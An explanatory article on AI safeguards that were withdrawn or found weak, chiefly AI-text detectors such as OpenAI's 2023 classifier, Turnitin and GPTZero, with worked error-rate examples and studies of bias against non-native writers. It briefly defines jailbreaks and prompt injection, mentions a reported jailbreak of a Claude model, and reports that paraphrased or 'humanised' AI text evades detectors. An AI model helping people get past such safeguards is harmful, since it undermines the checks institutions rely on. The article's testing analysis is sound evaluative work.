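# AI safety tools that were announced and later withdrawn or found weak

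## What does it mean for an AI safety tool to be retracted?

On 31 January 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a free tool that judged whether a person or an AI had written a piece of text. OpenAI took the tool offline on 20 July 2023 because of "its low rate of accuracy", according to a note it added to the launch announcement, *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023).

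AI safety tools, or safeguards, are technical measures meant to prevent, detect or limit harm from an AI system or its output. Companies have announced many safeguards and later withdrawn, shelved or suspended them. Others have stayed on the market after outside testers found them weak. "Retraction" is a loose term for all of these outcomes. A journal that retracts a paper normally attaches a notice giving the reason. Developers of AI safeguards have no common procedure like this, so unless a regulator steps in, each company decides whether to explain the change and whom to tell.

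### Kinds of safeguard

Many safeguards are classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. A detector is a classifier that predicts whether AI made a piece of content, using only the content itself. Commercial text detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero, which researchers often test, rely on wording patterns that language models tend to produce.

A watermark works differently, because the AI's developer puts it there. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains the method in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). A language model writes one word at a time, and at many points several words would do equally well. Normally a random number determines the choice, but with watermarking, a secret key combined with the few preceding words determines it. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone who has the key can check whether the words match the choices it would have produced.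 The check is more reliable on longer passages because they contain more choices. Computer code usually carries less of a watermark than ordinary prose because it has more points where only one continuation is right, as after "2 + 2 =", and the key has no effect there. The check can indicate that Claude probably had a part in a text, but a missing watermark is no evidence that a human wrote it.

Provenance metadata is a signed record, attached to a file, of how it was made. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and both camera makers and AI companies use it. The record is separate from the picture itself, and OpenAI lists screenshots, resizing and changes of file format among the things that can break it. For that reason, OpenAI puts both C2PA metadata and a watermark on the images its models generate.

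Moderation classifiers score what people post online. Perspective, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, rates comments by their likely effect on a conversation and leaves the website to decide what to do about a bad score. Filters apply the same idea to AI models. They check the user's request, the model's answer or both, and block what the developer has ruled out. The main threats to filters are jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce output its safeguards should block, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model reads and meant to make it act against its user's wishes.

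### Error rates and the decision threshold

A classifier usually produces a score, and someone has to choose the decision threshold, the score at which the tool raises a flag. The customer may make this choice. According to *Discourse Google Perspective API*, the guide to the Perspective plug-in for the web forum software Discourse, the default thresholds were "reasonably high" and operators could adjust them.

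Three numbers measure how well a tool performs at a given threshold. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of cases the tool should flag that it does flag. The false positive rate is the share of cases it should leave alone that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that it should have flagged.

Suppose a university runs a detector over 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100 and students wrote 900. The detector scores each essay from 0 to 1. With invented but plausible results, three thresholds might give this:

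| Threshold | AI essays flagged (of 100) | Student essays flagged (of 900) | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 9 | 50% | 1% | 85% |
| 0.7 | 80 | 45 | 80% | 5% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 180 | 95% | 20% | 35% |

Changing the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, because some student essays score high and some AI essays score low. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts the number of missed AI essays from 50 to 5 but raises the number of wrongly flagged students from 9 to 180. Reducing both errors at once requires a detector that better separates the two groups' scores.

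Precision also depends on how common the target is. If *p* is the share of AI essays in the pile, then

precision = (true positive rate × *p*) / (true positive rate × *p* + false positive rate × (1 − *p*)).

If AI wrote only 10 of the 1,000 essays, the detector at the strictest threshold in the table would correctly flag 5 of them and wrongly flag about 10 of the other 990. Its precision would fall from 85% to about a third, even though the detector had not changed.

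Real products show the same trade-off. GPTZero labels a text "AI", "Mixed" or "Human" and gives a confidence level. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports a very low false positive rate for GPTZero's "AI" label. The rate rose about tenfold when the study also counted "Mixed" labels and accepted lower confidence. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors and found that Originality.ai caught more AI text but also flagged more human text by mistake.

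A detection rate is therefore of little use without the false positive rate. OpenAI gave both when it introduced a text watermark in October 2026. At a target false positive rate of 1%, its detector found the mark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and 95% of those twice as long, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) also gives both rates for a recent version of Pangram, which caught 96.7% of fully AI-written documents and flagged no human-written ones.

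A detector's detection rate and false-positive rate describe only its performance on the texts used to measure them. Opace (2026), a small vendor, advertised a set of detection rules that caught 66.7% of AI text with no false positives on 169 human documents. It withdrew the figure within days. About three quarters of the human documents in its test collection were encyclopaedia entries and question-and-answer text, which barely trigger the rules. On more representative long-form writing, the same rules flagged roughly one in four human documents.

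### How people test safeguards, and who does it

Ordinary text is the easy case because nobody is trying to fool the tool. A European Commission (2026) study of ways to mark and detect AI-written text therefore distinguishes between effectiveness (the ability to tell AI text from human text) and robustness (which includes resilience to editing). How much a result shows about robustness depends on how the test was designed.

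A static test uses a fixed list of attacks or samples, chosen before the tester saw the defence. It is easy to run and repeat, and it lets people compare products. For example, *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human-written texts drawn at random from a public benchmark, and both classified every text correctly. That is a good result, though zero errors in 200 texts is still statistically compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 1.5%.

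In an adaptive test, the attacker knows about the defence and adjusts to it. This is closer to the conditions a safeguard faces after launch, when users can keep trying until something works. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) includes a partial version of such a test. It tested Pangram and GPTZero on AI rewrites of paper abstracts that had been "humanised", or reworked to pass as human writing, and both tools missed more than 96% of them. Compared with the perfect score on the benchmark texts, this result shows that a tool's performance on undisguised text predicts little about its performance against someone trying to evade it.

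The distinction matters just as much for filters. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that when Anthropic restored its model Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026 after a reported jailbreak, it had added a classifier that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases". That figure covers one technique that Anthropic already knew about, and doesn't estimate how well the classifier would work against an attacker who studies it and tries something else.

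An evaluation is independent if the people who run it neither built nor sell the safeguard, and if they state what access they had. Anyone can buy a subscription to a commercial detector and test it, but outsiders need the developer's permission to test a watermark detector, because it is useless without the key. Rijo reported that OpenAI decides case by case which researchers and expert organisations may use its detector. Anthropic has a request form for access to its own. Developers can also mix outside and in-house testing. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before launch. It gave one overall verdict for all of them, so readers can't tell what the outsiders alone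 had found.

### Six outcomes

With these terms in hand, the events that "retraction" lumps together come apart into six groups. The table gives one case of each.

| Outcome | Case | Launch or announcement | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn for poor accuracy | OpenAI's text classifier | 31 January 2023 | OpenAI took it offline on 20 July 2023 |
| Shelved before release | Apple's scanning of iCloud photos for known child abuse images | August 2021 | Apple postponed it in 2021 and dropped it in December 2022 |
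| Suspended after a flaw | Nikon's C2PA service for the Z6III camera | 27 August 2025 | Nikon confirmed a flaw on 4 September 2025 and suspended the service |
| Closed for other stated reasons | Jigsaw's Perspective | 2017 | The service ends on 31 December 2026 |
| Kept while the claim is corrected | Workado's AI Content Detector | On sale before April 2025 | A US regulator filed a complaint in April 2025; a final order on advertising followed |
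| Kept though outside tests found it weak | GPTZero | Marketed in 2026 with a false positive rate under 1% | A test published in August 2026 found high flag rates on lightly edited human text |

OpenAI's classifier is the only clear case of a developer withdrawing a tool because it did not work well enough. Apple never launched its scanning for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), so there is no record of its errors in use. The company eventually cited privacy, saying that searching for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance" (quoted in MacRumors, *Apple Provides Further Clarity on Why It Abandoned Plan to Detect CSAM*, 2023). Jigsaw attributes the end of Perspective to lower demand for a standalone tool in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The table lists such reasons as "stated" because outsiders cannot easily check them.

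The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, acted against Workado's advertising, but the product could stay on sale. Under the final order, the company may make claims about accuracy only if it has competent and reliable evidence for them.

GPTZero's place in the table is the most open to dispute. Besides the disguised texts, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* covers human-written abstracts that a language model had only polished. GPTZero flagged 38% of those from 2013–15 and 49% of those from 2023–25. It flagged none of the untouched abstracts from 2013–15, which is consistent with the vendor's claim for text written without AI. Whether a flag on a polished abstract is a mistake depends on what the user wants to know. For a university that allows AI proofreading, it is a serious mistake.

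Each entry in the table also gives a tool's status only as of a certain date. OpenAI had a text watermark in 2024 but held it back, partly out of concern for people who use its models for harmless purposes (TechRadar, *OpenAI has an AI text detector but doesn't want to release it*). The watermark looked shelved until October 2026, when the company announced text watermarking for the European Union in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*.

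### Two questions for every case

The meaning of a withdrawal depends on how much the developer claimed at launch. When OpenAI released its classifier, it said that the tool caught only 26% of AI-written text in its tests and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. Nikon presented its service as a solution for media organisations and others who need "a high level of trustworthiness", and suspended it little more than a week later. Workado told customers that it had developed its detector on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model was suited only to academic writing.

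Users learned of these changes in different ways. OpenAI updated its old blog post "with little fanfare", in the words of Times Higher Education, and visitors to the tool found a "Page Not Found" message, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI's AI Text Classifier no longer available*. Nikon posted a public notice with an apology and later emailed registered customers individually, in a message reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*. Apple told the press in December 2022 that it had dropped its plan but explained why only the following year, after a child safety group pressed it, as TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023) recounts. Workado must email eligible customers about the order against it. Jigsaw put a notice on Perspective's website, and at least one forum operator learned the news while switching the plug-in off.

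## Why did OpenAI withdraw its AI text classifier?

OpenAI withdrew the classifier in July 2023, citing its low accuracy. But it had already published the tool's poor scores in the launch announcement that January, so low accuracy alone doesn't explain why OpenAI released the tool and then withdrew it. The best clue to what changed is a help page that OpenAI wrote for teachers soon after the withdrawal.

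### How OpenAI built it

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. By the time schools reopened in January, New York City, Los Angeles and other large US school districts had begun to block it, according to *ChatGPT just created a new tool to catch students trying to cheat* (O'Brien and Gecker, 2023). OpenAI released the classifier on 31 January and addressed a section of the announcement to educators.

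The classifier was OpenAI's second detector. In 2019 the company released one for text from GPT-2, an early language model, and claimed 95% accuracy. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that later evaluations found much lower accuracy.

To build the classifier, OpenAI first collected texts that it believed people had written. They came from Wikipedia, a 2019 collection of web pages, and sample answers that people had written to train an earlier OpenAI model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases AI text detector for ChatGPT and other models*. OpenAI split each text into a prompt and a response, then had various language models, its own and other organisations', respond to the same prompt. This produced pairs of texts on the same topic, one written by a person and one by AI. OpenAI then fine-tuned (further trained) an existing language model on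 these pairs to tell the two kinds apart. Because both texts in a pair cover the same topic, the model has to detect differences in the writing and can't succeed just by learning which subjects AI writes about.

"We don't fundamentally know what kind of pattern it pays attention to," Jan Leike, the head of OpenAI's alignment team, told O'Brien and Gecker about the classifier.

### The launch figures

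The classifier gave each text a score from 0 to 1 and showed the user one of five labels. OpenAI set a high threshold for the top label, "likely AI-generated", to keep false positives low. It then tested the tool on a "challenge set" of English texts. The table gives the results that The Decoder reported. The last column gives the probability that AI wrote a text with that label, calculated from these results and assuming that AI wrote 20% of all the texts.

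| Label | Score | Share of human texts | Share of AI texts | Chance that AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | below 0.1 | 5% | 2% | 9% |
| Unlikely | 0.1 to 0.45 | 15% | 10% | 14% |
| Unclear | 0.45 to 0.9 | 50% | 34% | 15% |
| Possibly | 0.9 to 0.98 | 21% | 28% | 25% |
| Likely | above 0.98 | 9% | 26% | 42% |

The bottom row shows the figures OpenAI gave in its announcement, with 26% of AI text and 9% of human text labeled "likely" AI-generated. A user who also treated "possibly" as a flag would have caught 54% of AI text but flagged 30% of human text. Only a fifth of human texts were labeled "unlikely" or "very unlikely", the two labels that would clear a student.

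Another measure, the area under the curve (AUC), doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The classifier scored 0.97 on OpenAI's validation set, which would normally resemble the training data, but only 0.66 on the harder challenge set. The 2019 detector did worse on both, with 0.95 on the validation set and 0.43, which is worse than guessing, on the challenge set.

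OpenAI listed six limitations of the classifier. It was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, and it sometimes labelled human writing as AI-written with high confidence. It did much worse in languages other than English and was unreliable on computer code. It couldn't judge very predictable text, such as a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, which is the same whoever writes it. People could evade it by editing AI-written text. On text unlike its training data, it was sometimes "extremely confident in a wrong prediction". The Decoder reported that OpenAI had not evaluated the tool on student essays or on texts that a person and an AI had written together, which was the most important gap for schools.

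### What a flag meant for a teacher

Suppose a school runs 1,000 essays through the classifier, and AI wrote 200 of them. At the launch rates, the tool flags 52 of the 200 AI-written essays (26%) and 72 of the 800 student-written essays (9%). Only 42% of the 124 flags are correct, so a teacher who accused every flagged student would be wrong more often than right. If AI wrote 500 of the essays, the tool would flag 130 correctly and 45 wrongly, so 74% of the flags would be correct.

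A teacher doesn't know which of these situations applies, and surveys help only a little. *Perception, performance, and detectability of conversational artificial intelligence across 32 university courses* (Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that 74% of students surveyed in five countries that January would use ChatGPT to assist with their studies the next term, but assistance includes many uses besides handing in its text.

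AI texts were about 2.9 times as likely as human texts to get the top label (26% versus 9%), so a flag multiplies the odds that AI wrote the essay by 2.9. With 200 AI essays and 800 student essays, the odds rise from 1 to 4 to 2.9 to 4, which is the same 42%. If the student also can't explain the essay's argument, the teacher might start from even odds, and the flag would raise the probability to 74%. OpenAI's advice to use the tool only as a complement to other evidence therefore made sense. The absence of a flag was even weaker evidence, since AI wrote 148 of the 876 unflagged essays, or 17%, compared with 20% before the test.

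### What outside testers found

These calculations use the challenge-set rates, but outside testers found far fewer false positives. Ibrahim and colleagues tested the classifier on student and ChatGPT answers to 280 questions from courses at New York University Abu Dhabi, counting both "possibly" and "likely" as flags. The tool wrongly flagged 5% of student answers, compared with 30% of human texts in the challenge set under the same rule, and it caught about half of the AI-written text in both tests. At the coursework rates, the school with 200 AI essays would get 102 correct flags and 40 wrong ones, a precision of 72%.

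Two other tests also found that the tool rarely labelled human writing as AI-generated. *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content* (2023) reports that it labelled 3.7% of human-written computer science abstracts "possibly" AI-generated and none "likely", though it labelled 45% "unclear". *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues, 2023) compared 14 detectors on 54 documents. OpenAI's tool wrongly flagged none of the 18 that people had written, although with so small a sample the true rate of false positives could be as high as about 15%.

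The bigger problem was that the tool missed AI text. In the same comparison, it missed 5 of 18 unaltered ChatGPT texts, 4 of 9 that a person had edited and 7 of 9 that software had paraphrased. It classified 54% of all the documents correctly and with confidence. Seven other detectors did better, including OpenAI's own GPT-2 detector from 2019, which scored 72% but wrongly flagged two human texts.

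Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a harder paraphrasing test. They put ChatGPT's answers through several settings of a commercial paraphraser and counted an answer as missed if at least one version went unflagged. The classifier missed 98% of the answers. If every student who used AI had paraphrased their answers this way, the school in the example would get 4 correct flags and 40 wrong ones.

### The withdrawal

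The press began covering OpenAI's note of 20 July 2023 a few days later. The trade site Voicebot reported the change on 24 July in *OpenAI Quietly Removes AI Writing Detector*. CNN (Kelly, *ChatGPT creator pulls AI detection tool due to 'low rate of accuracy'*) and Times Higher Education reported it the same week.

In the note, OpenAI wrote that it was working to incorporate feedback and researching "more effective provenance techniques for text". It also mentioned a commitment to help people recognise AI-generated audio and images. This probably referred to the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discontinues its AI text detector due to lack of accuracy*. The review *AI for scientific integrity* reports that OpenAI had not released another version of the classifier as of September 2025.

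### What did OpenAI learn in six months?

The classifier's unreliability "was known all along", as The Decoder pointed out, which casts doubt on the usual account that OpenAI tried to detect AI text, found that it couldn't, and gave up. The Decoder also wondered whether OpenAI had released the tool as a kind of "anti-marketing" against detectors in general, but there is no evidence for that. There is also little evidence of what OpenAI learned from the release, because it published neither the feedback it had asked for nor a new measurement of accuracy.

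The closest substitute is OpenAI's help page from around the start of September 2023. OpenAI originally answered the question "Do AI detectors work?" with "In short, no", and included its own tool among those that had not proved reliable, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits that AI Writing Detectors Don't Work*. The answer in OpenAI's *How can educators respond to students presenting AI-generated content as their own?* is now "In short, not in our experience". OpenAI adds that it can't comment on other developers' tools, but further down the page it still says that detectors cannot accurately identify AI content.

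The page describes several findings from OpenAI's own research, most of which were public before the withdrawal. One is that its detector labelled Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence as AI-generated. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who co-wrote the launch announcement, had mentioned both examples in an April 2023 interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), while the tool was still online. He wasn't surprised that detectors struggled with antiquated English. OpenAI had listed another finding, that small edits defeat detection, among the tool's limitations at launch.

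OpenAI writes that there were "indications" of bias against people who had learned English as a second language, a problem the launch announcement had not mentioned. It gives no figures, but outside researchers had already published some for other detectors. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven widely used detectors on 91 essays from an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of those essays, compared with about 5% of essays by American eighth-graders. A 2026 review, *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, found a similar gap across six experiments, with median rates of 56% and 3%.

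The classifier may also have become less accurate after launch. Aaronson told AXRP that because language models are meant to predict what a human would write, "you would expect the same discriminator model to get worse and worse" as they improve. OpenAI had already found in tests that text from larger models was harder to detect. The company released GPT-4 six weeks after the classifier, so the 26% figure was probably out of date by July, though OpenAI has not confirmed this.

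On the help page, OpenAI also writes that detectors weren't dependable enough when teachers might use them for decisions with "potentially lasting consequences" for students. This is a judgement about how people would use the tool, since an error rate that is acceptable in an experiment can be unacceptable in a disciplinary case. OpenAI could therefore have changed its mind about the risk without learning anything new about the error rate.

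### Should OpenAI have released it?

OpenAI said it released the classifier "to get feedback on whether imperfect tools like this one are useful". There is a reasonable case for doing so. Detectors already on the market made much bolder claims. GPTZero, for example, said it correctly identified 99% of human-written articles, according to *OpenAI Quietly Removes AI Writing Detector*. OpenAI published its classifier's error rates and made the tool free, which let outsiders check it within months.

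The error rates also matter less when nobody acts on the result for a single text. Someone investigating 1,000 posts from a suspected disinformation network would expect about 90 flags if people had written them all and about 260 if AI had, a difference that is easy to see. OpenAI named detecting disinformation campaigns as a possible use, but it hadn't tested the tool on them either.

Teachers, however, do act on single texts. At OpenAI, Leike said that nobody should rely solely on the tool, and the policy researcher Lama Ahmad told CNN that teachers "need to be really careful" about using it in dishonesty cases. But on launch day, a technology specialist for a Maryland school district told O'Brien and Gecker that districts like his would eventually unblock ChatGPT, especially once the detection service was in place. Weber-Wulff and colleagues reported, from their own experience and conversations,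 that many academics believed detectors' results. A student had little chance of rebutting a flag because, unlike in plagiarism cases, there was no source document to compare, and OpenAI itself couldn't explain how the classifier reached its result.

Nobody has published a count of the students accused because of OpenAI's tool, so the harm might have been small. But OpenAI could have tested the classifier on student essays before offering it to teachers, or released it only to researchers at first. The feedback argument would also be stronger if OpenAI had published the feedback.

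Several detectors built outside OpenAI, including Turnitin's, had already beaten its classifier in the comparison by Weber-Wulff and colleagues. OpenAI's inside knowledge gave the classifier little advantage, since it saw only the finished text and had to cover other companies' models too. Some observers still took the withdrawal as a bad sign for detection in general. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at UNSW Sydney, wrote in a post quoted by Times Higher Education that if the company that builds the chatbots gives up on detecting them, "there's probably no hope for outsiders". But schools didn't give up on detection. In a 2024 survey cited by *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, two thirds of American teachers said that they used detectors regularly.

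## How accurate were commercial AI-text detectors when others tested them?

Many companies that sell AI-text detectors have claimed much higher accuracy than OpenAI did for its classifier. Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, advertised its AI Content Detector as 98.3% accurate on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the detector was about 53% accurate on general-purpose text.

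The FTC blamed the model's training data. According to its complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025), Workado's detector used a free model that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis. The students had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and had published their test results online. Workado took the 98.3% figure from their results on academic text, but promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and other plain-language text without ever testing it on such text.

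The students had also tested the model on non-academic text, where its best overall accuracy was 74.5%. The 53% is the share of AI-written non-academic texts that the model caught. Chris Mufarrige, an FTC director, said the product "did no better than a coin toss". That is fair for a marketer who wanted to know whether AI-written copy would pass as human. But a coin toss would also flag half of all human texts. If half the texts in the students' test were human, and the 74.5% and 53% come from the same test, the model wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human texts.

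The FTC called this "independent testing" in its announcement, though the testers had built the model themselves. Workado could have read the results before it advertised its detector. It settled without formally acknowledging wrongdoing, according to CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors' capabilities*.

### Turnitin's error rate

Turnitin, which sells plagiarism-checking software to universities, added an AI detector in April 2023 and claimed a false positive rate of 1%. Seven weeks later, Turnitin (2023) reported that real-world use was "yielding different results from our lab". To investigate, the company ran the detector on 800,000 academic texts written before ChatGPT's release. False positives were more common in documents where the detector flagged less than 20% of the text as AI-written, and in the first and last few sentences of a document.

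Turnitin put an asterisk next to scores below 20%, raised the minimum document length from 150 to 300 words and changed how it handled opening and closing sentences. It also narrowed its accuracy claim, saying that the false positive rate was under 1% for documents that scored above 20% and giving no rate for lower scores. By 2026 it no longer reported scores below 20%, according to Times Higher Education's *'Inconsistent' AI detection 'should prompt assessment rethink'* (2026).

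Customers had also asked how often the tool highlighted the wrong sentences, and Turnitin reported a "sentence-level false positive rate" of about 4%. Chechitelli explains in *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences* that a highlighted sentence has a 4% chance of being human-written. That is a precision of 96%, not a false positive rate. The precision would probably be lower in a class where few students use AI.

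Small independent tests support Turnitin's claim that it rarely flags human work. Lucky Atamhenwan of Central Queensland University, who also founded an AI company, ran 81 essays through the detector. It flagged none of the fully human ones, Times Higher Education reported. In mixed essays, its estimates of the share of AI text were often too high when AI had written 15% to 40% of the words and consistently too low when AI had written 70% or more.

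Turnitin misses some AI text in order to keep its false positive rate low. Van Vlasselaer, Van Droogenbroeck and Spruyt tested four detectors on 160 long papers in a 2026 study, summarised in the online training module *A flag is not a verdict* (2026). ChatGPT's "deep research" mode wrote 40 of the papers in full, and Turnitin gave none of those a score of 20% or more. Josh Johnston, Turnitin's vice-president of AI, told Times Higher Education that the company deliberately accepted missing some AI text to avoid unfounded accusations.

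### Why universities switched it off

Several universities stopped using Turnitin's detector. Vanderbilt University's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) uses Turnitin's own claimed error rate of 1%. At that rate, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers Vanderbilt submitted to Turnitin in 2022. The university also complained that Turnitin had enabled the feature with less than 24 hours' notice, offered no way to disable it at the time and gave no detailed account of how it worked. Southern Methodist University let its trial licence lapse at the end of 2023, and SMU (2023) cited the tool's "extremely limited success and negative track-record".

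More universities dropped the detector in 2025 and 2026. The University of Waterloo in Canada did so in September 2025, and the University of Cape Town followed on 1 October (Nozulela, 2025, *UCT discontinues AI detection tools, including Turnitin's AI Score*). Curtin University in Australia dropped it in January 2026, according to *Catching the wrong students*, an article from the British higher education think tank HEPI. The University of the Free State in South Africa ended all AI detection from 1 July 2026 over concerns about accuracy, bias and due process, according to the university's announcement (du Toit, 2026).

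Washington State University cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. In a memo to instructors, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*, Davis (2026) calculates that a 1% error rate could have produced about 1,485 false flags among the 148,547 pieces of student work the university ran through Turnitin in autumn 2024. Between 2023 and 2025, a third of the university's hearings on alleged AI use cleared the student because the accuser had submitted a detector result with no other evidence. Turnitin itself advises against bringing cases on that basis. These outcomes don't show that the flags were wrong, since the cases failed for lack of other evidence.

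A student's risk of being falsely flagged also grows with the number of assignments. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* found higher false positive rates per applicant than per essay, because each applicant submits several essays. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of human-written essays and its errors were independent, a student who submitted 20 essays would have an 18% chance of at least one false flag.

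Some of these decisions relied on old evidence. The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites studies from 2023 and 2024, when the tools were weaker, to support its statement that detectors are unreliable.

Other universities stopped using Turnitin's detector for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The University of New England in Australia no longer needed it because the university now allows unrestricted AI use in ordinary coursework and holds its secure assessments under controlled conditions. Arcadia University in the United States didn't renew its contract in 2026 because new terms would have let Turnitin train AI on student papers. The University of Southampton in Britain gave up Turnitin's products altogether because of similar terms, according to its *Announcement of moving away from Turnitin*.

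### From RAID to the Chicago study

Early independent tests gave universities good reason to doubt the detectors. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) noted in *RAID* that many detectors were claimed to be at least 99% accurate, but few developers had tested them on shared data. They built a benchmark of over 6 million AI texts from 11 models, covering eight kinds of writing, and ran 12 detectors on it. The detectors were easily fooled by disguised text, text from unfamiliar models, and changes to the settings that control how a model picks its next word.

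Those results describe the detectors of 2024. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), a University of Chicago study, is the strongest evidence that commercial tools have improved. The researchers collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, product reviews, novels and résumés. They had four AI models write a counterpart to each passage, matched in length and content, and tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one trained on text from GPT-2. They declared no financial ties to the vendors.

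Their headline result is that Pangram made almost no errors. But for that comparison they tuned the threshold separately for each detector and each genre, using the test passages themselves, and an ordinary customer can't do this. They also reported results at fixed thresholds. With a threshold of 0.5 for every detector, the results were:

| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed (range across four models) |
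|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% |
| Open-source GPT-2 detector | 95% | 0.5–1.8% |

Pangram produced fewer false positives than GPTZero, but GPTZero missed slightly fewer AI passages on average. The open-source tool caught nearly all AI text only because it flagged nearly everything as AI.

GPTZero objected that the researchers had read the wrong field in its output. It reran the benchmark and reported that it outperformed Pangram, though this rerun was not independent.

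Jabarian and Imas also proposed a way to choose a detector. An institution decides the highest false positive rate it can accept, adjusts each tool to stay below that limit, and compares how much AI text the tools miss. With a limit of 0.5%, Pangram was the only tool that still caught nearly all the AI text.

Later tests found similarly low false positive rates. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on 495 human passages by 99 published authors. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, while Originality.ai flagged 19, 16 of them fiction. All three caught at least 99% of AI passages written from a simple prompt. *Synthetic Sources?* reports that Pangram and GPTZero caught all 200 texts its researchers generated with recent models.

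Most of these tests use writing from before ChatGPT because researchers can be confident that people wrote it, but much of it is public, and vendors may have trained their detectors on the same texts. The admissions study is a useful check because old application essays are unlikely to be in anyone's training data. In that study, Pangram's and GPTZero's "AI" labels both had very low false positive rates.

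*Frontier models need only one text* found that the best general-purpose commercial AI models matched trained detectors overall. One of them cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram 4.1.

### Is the bias against non-native writers still there?

In 2023, Liang and colleagues reported a 61% false positive rate for essays by non-native speakers, the finding that did most to discredit detectors. All seven detectors in the study wrongly flagged the same 20% or so of the essays, according to The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023).

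Liang's explanation is based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next word of a text. AI text tends to have low perplexity because it is made of likely words. Non-native writers often have a smaller vocabulary, which also makes their text more predictable. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), Liang's thesis, describes an experiment that supports this explanation. The detectors flagged far fewer of the non-native essays after the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the word choices, and they flagged more essays by American eighth-graders after ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary. The detectors were therefore reacting at least partly to word choice.

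The study didn't include Turnitin, but one instructor told The Markup that Turnitin's tool flagged international students much more often. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, Turnitin responded that its false positive rate differed significantly between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, its new minimum length.

The 2026 study by Van Vlasselaer and colleagues tested four detectors on papers that non-native graduate students had written in English before 2019. Turnitin, Pangram and Copyleaks attributed none of this writing to AI, and GPTZero attributed at most 5% of any paper to it. This is good news for students writing theses, but the sample had only 40 human-written papers, so the true false positive rate could be as high as about 7%. The papers were also much longer than exam essays, and the study had no comparison group of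 native speakers.

In a much larger study, *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 openly available detectors on 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers, each in its original form and after a professional editor had revised it. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, false positive rates depended strongly on the detector, ranging from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for a simple detector based on word predictability.

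Editing texts to sound more native raised one detector's false positive rate from 25% to 32% and cut another's from 17% to 8%, although the writers and content were the same. Such editing therefore doesn't reliably prevent false flags.

In English, non-native speakers' writing tends to be more predictable than native speakers' writing, but this isn't true in every language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were on average less predictable than those by native speakers.

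Together, the 2026 studies show that the 61% figure is a poor guide to today's leading products. They don't prove that the gap has closed, because none of them compared how current commercial detectors perform on short English essays by native and non-native writers.

### What still lowers accuracy

Jabarian and Imas separately examined passages of under 50 words, such as brief reviews, which give a detector less to work with. Pangram's false positive rate rose to 2.5% for restaurant reviews and GPTZero's to 3.3%. Both also missed more AI text, especially in very short news items, although the study had only a handful of those. Originality.ai returned no score for some passages because they were too short, which is arguably the safer response.

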